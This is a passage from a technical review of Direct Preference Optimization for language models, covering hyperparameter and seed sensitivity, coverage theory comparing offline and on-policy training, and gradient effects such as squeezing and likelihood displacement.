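| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries of Reddit posts | $7\times10^{-7}$ | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.003 |
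| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.005 |

For the 3B model, the best beta differed fivefold between tasks. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate was the highest in the grid for both Llama models and the lowest for Mistral. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, an 8B Qwen3 model did best on UltraFeedback with a learning rate four times higher and a beta 13 times higher than the best values for Llama 3.1 8B. The results cannot be combined directly because the two grids barely overlap: the highest learning rate in one is the lowest in the shared part of the other. Still, no single default is best for all of these models.

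Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured the effect of tuning beta in two losses that originally had none, ORPO and ASFT. Both score a response by its odds, the probability of writing it divided by the probability of not writing it. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses, while ASFT scores each response separately. Compared with leaving beta at 1, which is equivalent to using the original preference term, tuning it raised the summarization win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT. For Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, tuning raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 and 8.3 points, respectively.

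After tuning, all eight methods in the summarization test had win rates between 87.2% and 92.6%. For ASFT, the choice of beta thus mattered far more than the choice between tuned methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the losses that compare the two responses directly, including DPO, still beat the losses that score them separately when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings. The ranking of the methods there therefore did not depend on single lucky runs.

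Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues had noticed the role of beta earlier, in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024). They used DPO to train Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a public safety dataset, with five betas between 0.01 and 0.5, several learning rates, and either one or three epochs. A reward model then scored the responses to prompts from a different dataset. Lower betas gave higher scores but more variation between runs, and the researchers judged 0.05 the best compromise.

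The form of the DPO loss may explain this. Reaching the same loss takes a gap between the two log-ratios that is 100 times as wide at beta 0.01 as at beta 1. A run with a low beta may therefore still be moving away from the reference model when training stops, so the learning rate and number of epochs determine how far it gets. If this is right, the low betas that gave the best scores in the Qwen3 sweeps also require the most careful choice of learning rate.

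### Variation between seeds

There is much less evidence on seeds. Mahadik and colleagues used one training seed for every DPO setting, so their grids cannot separate small effects of a setting from chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the broad pattern, since the settings rank similarly on the chat benchmarks across the three largest models. But a difference between two neighbouring settings on one model may be noise. The compute required makes repeats difficult. Training the 4B grid once took 1,787 GPU-hours, so five seeds per setting would take almost 9,000.

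Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, repeated their runs with three seeds, three models and five training paths. They studied how the mixture of political opinions in the training data affects a model's answers. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and trained on 25 rewordings of each of 100 questions. Each preference pair consisted of the two groups' majority answers, and the share of pairs in which the Democratic answer was the chosen one varied from 0% to 100% across mixtures, in steps of ten points.

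The outcome was an agreement score. Among the model's answers that matched either group, it was the share that matched the Democratic majority. For each mixture, they calculated the score's standard deviation over the three seeds, then took the root mean square of the eleven values. The seeds controlled the data order, the sampling in GRPO, and the initial values of the small adapter matrices trained in place of the full model.

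| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning lowered the variation on all three models. With about 100 test questions, a value of 0.023 is a difference of roughly two answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO generally reduces sensitivity to the seed. The clear exception is the path that ends with GRPO and then DPO, which had the highest variation of the five paths on Llama and OLMo but the lowest on Qwen3.

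The pairs in this experiment were off-policy, since survey respondents supplied the answers. Low seed variance is therefore possible without self-generated data. But these pairs were only mildly off-policy. Each answer was the number of one of two to five options, and the model had already had supervised fine-tuning on an even mixture of both groups' answers, so it likely assigned substantial probability to both responses before DPO began. UltraFeedback's long responses can be far less likely under the policy.

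The measure may also favour DPO. DPO pushed the models strongly towards whichever group had the majority in the training data, and a score close to 0 or 1 has little room to vary. DPO also made the models more confident in their answers, so a small change in probabilities was less likely to change which option was most probable. All eleven mixtures used the same three seeds, and Liu and colleagues ran DPO at a single learning rate and beta, so it remains open whether seeds matter more at riskier settings.

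GRPO was the only method in the experiment that trained on fresh samples from the policy. When each method directly followed supervised fine-tuning, GRPO varied more than DPO on all three models, though only barely on Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that sampling during training adds randomness, because different seeds produce different answers and hence different rewards. The comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy data, since GRPO also uses a different loss and training signal, but it gives a reason to doubt that fresh samples always make training steadier.

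### Changing the loss on the same data

If a different loss makes training steadier on the same pairs, the pairs cannot be the whole cause of the sensitivity. Ahrabian and colleagues provide such a comparison. Alongside DPO, they tested SimPO and a length-normalized version of DPO that they called LN-DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}h(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}h(y_l)\right)\right]$$

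A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it tends to vary more for long responses. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the log-ratio is 1.5 for a 30-token response and 15 for a 300-token one. In DPO, a single beta therefore acts much more strongly on long responses than on short ones. Dividing the log-ratio by response length removes this difference.

Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO had similar average scores at their best settings, but that DPO fell behind at other settings. DPO's best model won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO's best, while its 75th-percentile model won only 44.3% against SimPO's 75th-percentile model. SimPO and LN-DPO also had higher average scores than DPO across their hyperparameter grids, and their results varied less with beta.

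However, DPO's grid was much wider, with betas covering a fiftyfold range, compared with 2.5-fold for SimPO and 3.5-fold for LN-DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues had extended each range until the results levelled off or became extremely variable, which partly justifies the difference, but some of DPO's greater spread may still come from its wider grid. Many of DPO's weaker runs also failed to improve on the starting model, so the spread includes training that achieved too little as well as training that went too far. The comparison suggests that the loss affects sensitivity, but it doesn't establish by how much.

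Other methods adjust beta during training. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set it separately for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting value, $\bar M$ is the batch's average implicit reward margin, $M_0$ is a running average of earlier margins, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\beta_0=0.1$, $\alpha=0.6$ and the batch's margin is 0.5 above the running average, beta rises to 0.13. Batches in which the policy already separates chosen from rejected responses well get a higher beta, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The method also filters out pairs with unusual margins, so any gain in steadiness could come from the filtering as well as from the change in beta.

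*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced ε-DPO, which adjusts beta for each preference pair. ε-DPO estimates whether a slightly higher or lower beta would make the model separate the two responses more confidently, then moves beta in that direction. The estimate reuses outputs that DPO already computes from the policy and the reference model, so it needs no extra training run. The method does add a new setting, ε, which is the size of the trial change in beta.

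SimPER, from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), removes beta and the reference model altogether. Its loss subtracts the chosen response's typical probability per token from the rejected one's:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimPER}}=\mathbb E\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)-\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right)\right]$$

For a chosen response with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and a rejected one with −1.0, the loss is 0.368 − 0.301 = 0.067. The loss always lies between −1 and 1, and it has no setting that controls its scale. Removing beta leaves a team with one fewer hyperparameter to search, but they still have to choose a learning rate. On the chat benchmarks in the Qwen3 sweeps, the best learning rate varied far more between model sizes than the best beta did.

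## Why fixed pairs leave the policy underdetermined

One explanation for this sensitivity is that a fixed set of pairs contains too little information to determine the policy. The argument has four steps:

1. The loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives to the two responses in each pair.
2. Many policies share those ratios.
3. These policies differ in how likely they make responses that are absent from the data.
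4. The learning rate, beta and the stopping time therefore decide which of the policies training reaches.

If this is right, sampling new pairs from the policy during training should reduce the sensitivity, because the missing responses would enter the data.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A and B are in the data and C is not. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, beta is 1, and judges prefer A to B 80% of the time. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy makes A four times as likely as B. All three of these policies do so:

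| Policy | A | B | C | Average loss | Best policy if C's reward exceeds B's by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 2.4 |
| Q | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 6.6 |
| S | 0.632 | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.500 | 0 |

Each policy is the best one for some value of C's reward, and the pairs give no information about that value. If C is gibberish, Q writes gibberish 99.5% of the time without increasing the loss.

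Sampling from the policy brings C into the pairs. Two samples from P pair C with A or B 37.5% of the time. If a judge then prefers A to C, the loss on the new pair is 1.34 for P, 5.23 for Q and 0.22 for S, so the policies no longer have the same loss. Fresh samples are most informative before the policy concentrates on one response. If training has already reached Q, about 99% of the sampled pairs would be two copies of C, which have no effect on the DPO loss.

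### Losses that depend only on ratios

DPO and IPO fit the description in step 1. Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both responses leaves either loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, so a common shift does change its loss when the responses differ in length, but each pair still gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities. SimPER is an exception because its loss depends on the typical token probabilities themselves. If both fall towards zero, a negative loss rises towards zero.

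Some remedies remove this ambiguity without new samples. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a second equation. In one version, the log-probabilities of the two responses must have the same sum as under the reference model. In the example, this leaves a single solution, (0.6, 0.15, 0.25).

Guo and colleagues instead split the DPO loss into two terms. One raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it wins, and the other, a regularizer, keeps the policy close to the reference model. Standard DPO computes the regularizer only on the labelled pairs. If it were computed over all possible responses, the ratio of policy probability to reference probability would be the same for every unlabelled response, lower than for winning responses and higher than for losing ones. This rules out P and Q, in which C gains the most. There are too many possible responses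 to compute the regularizer over all of them, so they treat all unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

Both remedies set C's probability by a rule and add no evidence about its quality. They can make the solution unique, but if C is the best answer, only a comparison that includes C, or generalization from other responses, can reveal that.

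### How many policies fit the pairs

The example gives every response its own freely adjustable probability. In a language model, responses share parameters, so learning about A and B also changes C. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse a simple version in which features of a response determine its probability. Suppose the policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{w\phi(y)}$ and then rescales, where $\phi$ is a single feature with a value of 2 for A and 1 for B. The ratio of 4 forces $w$ to be 1.39, which also settles C:

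| Feature value of C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

In the second row, training lowers the probability of both responses in the data and raises the probability of one that is not in the data. This is correct if reward follows the feature. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can find the best response this way, so a fall in both probabilities is not always a fault.

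Real models lie between these extremes. Training on 61,000 pairs leaves much of a network with billions of parameters undetermined, but the network cannot adjust every response separately. A policy class can also be too restricted to represent the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest reward the class can represent, where the data determines which errors count most. In that case the choice of data affects the result even if only one policy minimizes the loss.

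### Responses outside the data

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even with unlimited pairs, the policy's choices can be arbitrary for responses that have zero probability under the data distribution. For a language model, nearly all responses are missing from any dataset. The chosen and rejected responses in the earlier DPO example had log-probabilities of −48 and −46 under the policy, so together they account for about $10^{-20}$ of its probability. How training changes the rest depends on how the network generalizes.

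*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where the data included only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response not covered by the data from 0.11 to 0.23. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes the theory behind this experiment by proving that a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. But the softmax at the end of a language model gives every response some positive probability, so this result has little practical value.

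*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses declined gradually during DPO training. A modified loss, BDPO, kept the combined probability stable, so the decline depends on both the offline data and how updates to unlikely responses move probability.

### What selects the policy

Theory only partly supports the claim that the training settings determine which of the policies with the same loss a run reaches. For linear models with a squared loss, the type IPO uses, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point, regardless of the learning rate or the choice of mini-batches. For a logistic loss like DPO's, on data that a linear model can separate perfectly, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that the parameters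 approach the direction with the largest margin from any starting point and with any learning rate small enough to converge. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this result to DPO by treating the margin as a linear function of the parameters near their starting values. In this simplified case, many policies fit the pairs, but the learning rate does not affect which one training approaches.

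Real training differs from this setting in two ways. It stops early, often after a single epoch, so the learning rate and number of updates determine how far the policy moves. It also uses non-linear networks, and *Implicit Sparse Regularization* (2021) notes that in some non-linear models the solution can depend on the starting point, learning rate and number of iterations.

Beta, by contrast, changes which ratio fits the pairs. In the example, the best ratio of A to B is $4^{1/\beta}$, which is 4 at beta 1, 16 at beta 0.5 and about a million at beta 0.1. Some of the sensitivity to beta would therefore remain even if the data covered every response.

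If policies with similar losses behave differently on responses outside the pairs, that would also help explain why held-out loss was a poor guide to good settings in the Qwen3 sweeps.

### Coverage: what offline and online methods need

Coverage describes how well the data represents the responses that a policy might write. Song and colleagues define *global coverage* as the existence of a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $y$,

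$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

Here $\mu$, the distribution that produced the training responses, is the reference model. A policy can put all its probability on any one response, so $\mu$ must assign every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Even for ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least about $10^{47}$.

Song and colleagues measure quality by the RLHF objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the data. This guarantee fails without global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference model gives nonzero probability to only two of three responses. If the implicit reward of both is too low by $\delta$,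 each gets only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its ideal probability, and the rest goes to the third response. With $\delta = 0.1$, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability at $\beta = 1$ and 63% at $\beta = 0.1$. Because its reference probability is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

The counterexample shows which policies a small loss allows, but not which one gradient descent reaches. The argument in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* implies that the third response would stay at zero if training began at the reference model.

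Online RLHF needs only *local coverage*, which bounds the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, so policies further away do not matter. The shortfall is proportional to the local constant, which is never larger than the global one. The local constant can still be very large, since the divergence can be as high as 20 when $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

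This separation depends on an assumption about rewards. Song and colleagues bound the rewards in RLHF, because developers routinely clip or normalize them, but place no such bound on DPO's implicit reward. They also show that DPO would have a similar guarantee if its policy stayed within the same divergence. The reward model in their comparison learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO, so the online method's advantage comes from measuring the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, not from new preference labels.

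Their hybrid method, HyPO, applies this by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the current policy. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with three seeds per model. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
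| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO scored higher and stayed closer to the reference model, but its results did not vary less between seeds. Three seeds are too few to show that they varied more. Coverage is probably not the whole reason online methods do better, since Tang and colleagues found in experiments that it did not explain the gap by itself.

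A stronger offline penalty is another option. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. For a response that has become 100 times as likely, the KL term is 4.6 and the chi-squared term is 100, so adding chi-squared penalizes large departures far more.

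### How the loss changes the requirement

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, combine coverage with the shape of the loss. They prove that, averaged over prompts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{G}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy that minimizes the loss on every possible pair, $\epsilon$ is how much the trained policy's loss exceeds that minimum, and $C$ measures how well the data covers $\pi^*$. $G$ bounds the gap between the two log-ratios. The curvature $c$ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. Where the loss is nearly flat, policies with almost the same loss can differ greatly.

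IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but DPO's logistic loss flattens exponentially as the gap grows. DPO therefore needs better coverage, or a lower loss, for the same guarantee. The theorem also assumes the policy class contains $\pi^*$. Real preferences may fit the model behind the squared loss less well than they fit Bradley-Terry.

Agarwal and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on the same fixed summarization pairs with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO peaked at a similar time and stayed near its best. Of the three betas tested (0.1, 0.5 and 1), DPO did best at 0.1, while IPO's results did not differ significantly between them. By the end, the average gap was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and the estimated curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0, respectively. A gap of 73 makes the factor $e^G$ about $10^{31}$,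 so the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the final DPO model.

IPO thus trained more steadily on the same data, but steadier training does not necessarily lead to better peak performance. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that, after careful tuning, none of the alternatives they tried did better than DPO.

Depending on the loss, training can fail to teach the model which response is better even within the pairs. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider two responses that mean almost the same thing. If every network in the class gives them nearly equal scores, a network that gives them identical scores has almost the lowest possible loss without having learned which is better. They prove that the loss must include a margin to avoid this, and suggest a smaller margin for responses with similar meanings. Coverage does not remove the problem, and fresh sampling may make it worse,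 since two samples from one policy are often alike.

### How on-policy sampling improves its own coverage

Kim and colleagues treat coverage as changing during training. In each round of their on-policy DPO, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. The new policy is closer to the target, so its samples cover the target better, and the next batch is more informative.

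Their theorem applies to linear softmax policies, which multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ a list of weights. It assumes that the target policy belongs to this class, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that each batch is large enough. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the target policy and under the policy that writes the samples. Let $C(r)$ be its worst value for policies whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of the target's. After one round with $n$ pairs, the new distance satisfies, roughly,

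$$r_{\text{new}}^2\approx\frac{a}{n}\,C(r)$$

where $a$ collects the remaining factors, such as the number of features. In the worst case, $C(r)$ is as large as $e^{2r}$. Starting at a distance of 5, with a batch just large enough to halve it, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
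| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

By the same formula, four batches from the starting policy would leave a distance of 1.25, and reaching 0.017 would take about 21,000 batches. However, batch size is critical, because with a quarter as many pairs per batch, the distance after the first round would still be 5.

An offline learner generally needs at least on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs to get within $\epsilon$ of the target, where $C$ is the coverage constant at the start. For on-policy DPO, the part that depends on coverage grows only as $C\ln(1/\epsilon)$. A second requirement, $R^2/\epsilon^2$, where $R$ limits the size of the weights, does not depend on coverage. With $C=10{,}000$ and $R=5$, ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 takes a million pairs offline and about 39,000 on-policy. An accuracy of 0.01 takes 100 million offline and 250,000 on-policy.

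"Offline" here means that all pairs come from the starting policy, so the theorem compares old self-generated data with new. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage of the target replaces $C$. Pairs from a well-chosen outside source could therefore be better than samples from the starting policy.

The theorem bounds error, not variation between settings or seeds. In this class of policies, the DPO loss has a single minimum, and the proof assumes that training finds it, so the learning rate, the stopping time and the order of the pairs do not affect the result. The offline learner's disadvantage comes from noisy estimates, so the theorem does not support the claim that training chooses among many policies with equal loss. The bound does limit the variation from drawing different responses and labels, since two runs that both end within $\epsilon$ of the target are within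 $2\epsilon$ of each other. The theorems by Song and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues also bound the shortfall of a policy with a given error or loss, without comparing runs.

Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, calculated before training, that spreads the samples across all directions of the feature space. In the first round, the fixed half gives an estimate that is reasonably accurate in every direction, so the resulting policy covers the target well. In the second round, samples from that policy make the estimate accurate for the responses the target would produce. The number of pairs needed grows with $dR^2/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, and no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Half the data is off-policy by design, so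 in this theory the data must cover the target well but need not come from the current policy. The sampler requires a known set of features, and Kim and colleagues did not include it in their language-model experiments.

### Gains across rounds in experiments

Kim and colleagues first tested ordinary on-policy DPO on summarization with Pythia-1.4B. Each of five rounds used new samples from the current policy, labelled by a reward model. The offline runs instead trained for five epochs on the first round's samples. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy models gained much more, while the offline models levelled off early and declined after the first epoch. The same model wrote both datasets, so authorship cannot explain the difference. But the on-policy runs trained on five times as many different responses and labels, which could have helped even without better coverage.

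They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy DPO, three epochs | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

On-policy DPO improved in every round and finished ahead of the off-policy model by 4.2 points on the length-controlled measure and 2.4 points on the plain one. The off-policy model scored higher on three of the six other benchmarks: ARC, TruthfulQA and, by only 0.01 points, MMLU. Each task used a single learning rate and a single beta for DPO, so the steady gains across rounds don't show how either method would perform with other settings.

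REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward directly, did not improve steadily even with fresh samples. Its length-controlled win rates over five on-policy rounds were 40.8%, 43.0%, 43.8%, 43.6% and 42.9%. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because REBEL ties each new policy to the previous one and then applies the full reward again. At a constant beta of 1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's relative odds by 2.7 after one round and by 148 after five. A corrected version, which subtracts part of the reward already learned, improved in every round and ended at 44.1%. But REBEL fell only 0.9 points from its peak, which could be noise on a benchmark of 805 instructions.

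## How updates on unlikely responses move probability

Coverage arguments compare the policies that training could end with, while a second causal argument looks at single updates. Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. If the policy would hardly ever write the rejected response, the downward push mostly moves probability to responses the policy already favours, which may not include the chosen one. Off-policy pairs contain more of these unlikely rejected responses, so according to this argument they make training more likely to go wrong.

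### The DPO gradient

Let $m=\beta h(y_w)-\beta h(y_l)$ be the implicit reward margin of a pair. The loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities change with the parameters, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_w-g_l\big)$$

$$\text{with}\quad g_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad g_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

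Both responses get the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. It equals $\beta/2$ for every pair at the start of training and shrinks as the policy separates the pair better than the reference model did. The weight doesn't depend on how likely the rejected response was to begin with, so DPO pushes equally hard against a plausible response and one the policy would never write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, calls such unlikely responses "easy negatives" and argues that DPO's weight often fails to suppress their gradient.

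For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the chosen response's log-probability changes by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term always raises the probability of the chosen response. The second lowers it when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the probability falls overall if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This can happen because $g_l$ is very long or closely aligned with $g_w$.

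### Pushing down an unlikely response

A language model computes a score, or *logit*, $s_i$ for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The derivative of $\log\pi_l$ with respect to $s_i$ is $1-\pi_l$ when $i=l$ and $-\pi_i$ otherwise. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that only pushes down token $l$ therefore lowers its logit by $\eta(1-\pi_l)$ and raises each other logit by $\eta\pi_i$, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

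Take four options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, and a step size of 1:

| Option | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.594 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.0008, yet A's probability rises by 0.099, nearly all of it from B and C. If C were the best answer, this step would have made it less likely. Repeating the step raises A to 0.89 and then 0.95, although D's probability is already close to zero. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all three alternatives.

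For small steps, a non-rejected option gains probability only if its current probability exceeds $\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi_l$. This threshold is 0.54 when D is rejected, so only A exceeds it, and −0.16 when A is rejected, so all the other options exceed it.

The argument applies to individual tokens, because any long response is extremely improbable as a whole, even one the policy sampled itself. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports average log-probabilities per token under Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese-English model. The average was −0.36 for rejected responses that the model had written itself, equivalent to a typical token probability of 70%, and −1.15, or 32%, for rejected responses from another model, Qwen1.5-7B.

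### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove that, in a simple softmax model, an update against a rejected option lowers its probability and raises that of whichever other option was most likely. They call this the *squeezing effect*. The remaining options tend to lose more probability when the distribution is already concentrated and when the rejected option is very unlikely.

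They then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and tracked several kinds of responses to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrasings of both became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they tracked the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

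Those tokens do not form a text the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preceding words of the chosen response. The rise does show that the model's predictions became far more concentrated, which Ren and Sutherland offer as a reason models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. Eight epochs of training is also far more than the single epoch many teams use.

If unlikely rejected responses cause the damage, making them likelier before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, instead of on the chosen ones alone, and then running the usual DPO. Two language models compared the results with those of the standard procedure:

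| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model started slightly behind, as expected after training on worse responses, and moved ahead during DPO. Both procedures used pairs from the same outside writers, which suggests that the gain came from how likely the responses were rather than who wrote them. But the extra fine-tuning also exposed the model to twice as many responses, which could explain part of the gain. A follow-up, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), applies the same reasoning to on-policy DPO, where the rejected samples come from the current policy. The model already tends to give these samples high probability, so pushing them down causes less squeezing.

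*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) connects squeezing to the curvature of the loss. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks prediction errors fastest along the directions where the loss curves most. Pushing a response's probability down reverses the sign of the update, so errors grow fastest along those same directions. In a quadratic approximation with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1+\eta\lambda$ instead of $1-\eta\lambda$. Over 200 steps, the error grows by a factor of about 7 if $\eta\lambda=0.01$ and about 52 if the learning rate is doubled. Real growth levels off as probabilities approach 0 or 1, but this compounding may explain why a modest change in learning rate can matter so much. To counter squeezing, the paper uses sharpness-aware minimization, an existing optimizer that steers training towards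 flatter regions of the loss.

Removing the downward push altogether could hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) analysed DPO's upward and downward terms separately and found that, later in training, the downward term shapes behaviour outside the training distribution. This may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

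### Likelihood displacement and an objection

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls while the preference loss also falls. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

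Ren and Sutherland proposed squeezing as the explanation, but Razin and colleagues object that displacement cannot happen in the simple model where Ren and Sutherland derived the effect. The model has one prompt, single-token responses, and a fixed *hidden embedding*, the vector the network computes from the text so far. Training changes only the last layer, which turns this vector into logits. The upward push on the chosen token lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, and the downward push on the rejected token raises every other logit by the same rule. When the two pushes have equal weight, these side effects cancel, so the chosen logit rises by $\eta$, the rejected logit falls by $\eta$, and the other logits do not change.

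In the four-option example, suppose that C is the chosen option and D the rejected one. A step of size 1 that pushes C up and D down raises C from 0.099 to 0.230 and lowers A from 0.70 to 0.60. Pushing D down alone lowered C and raised A.

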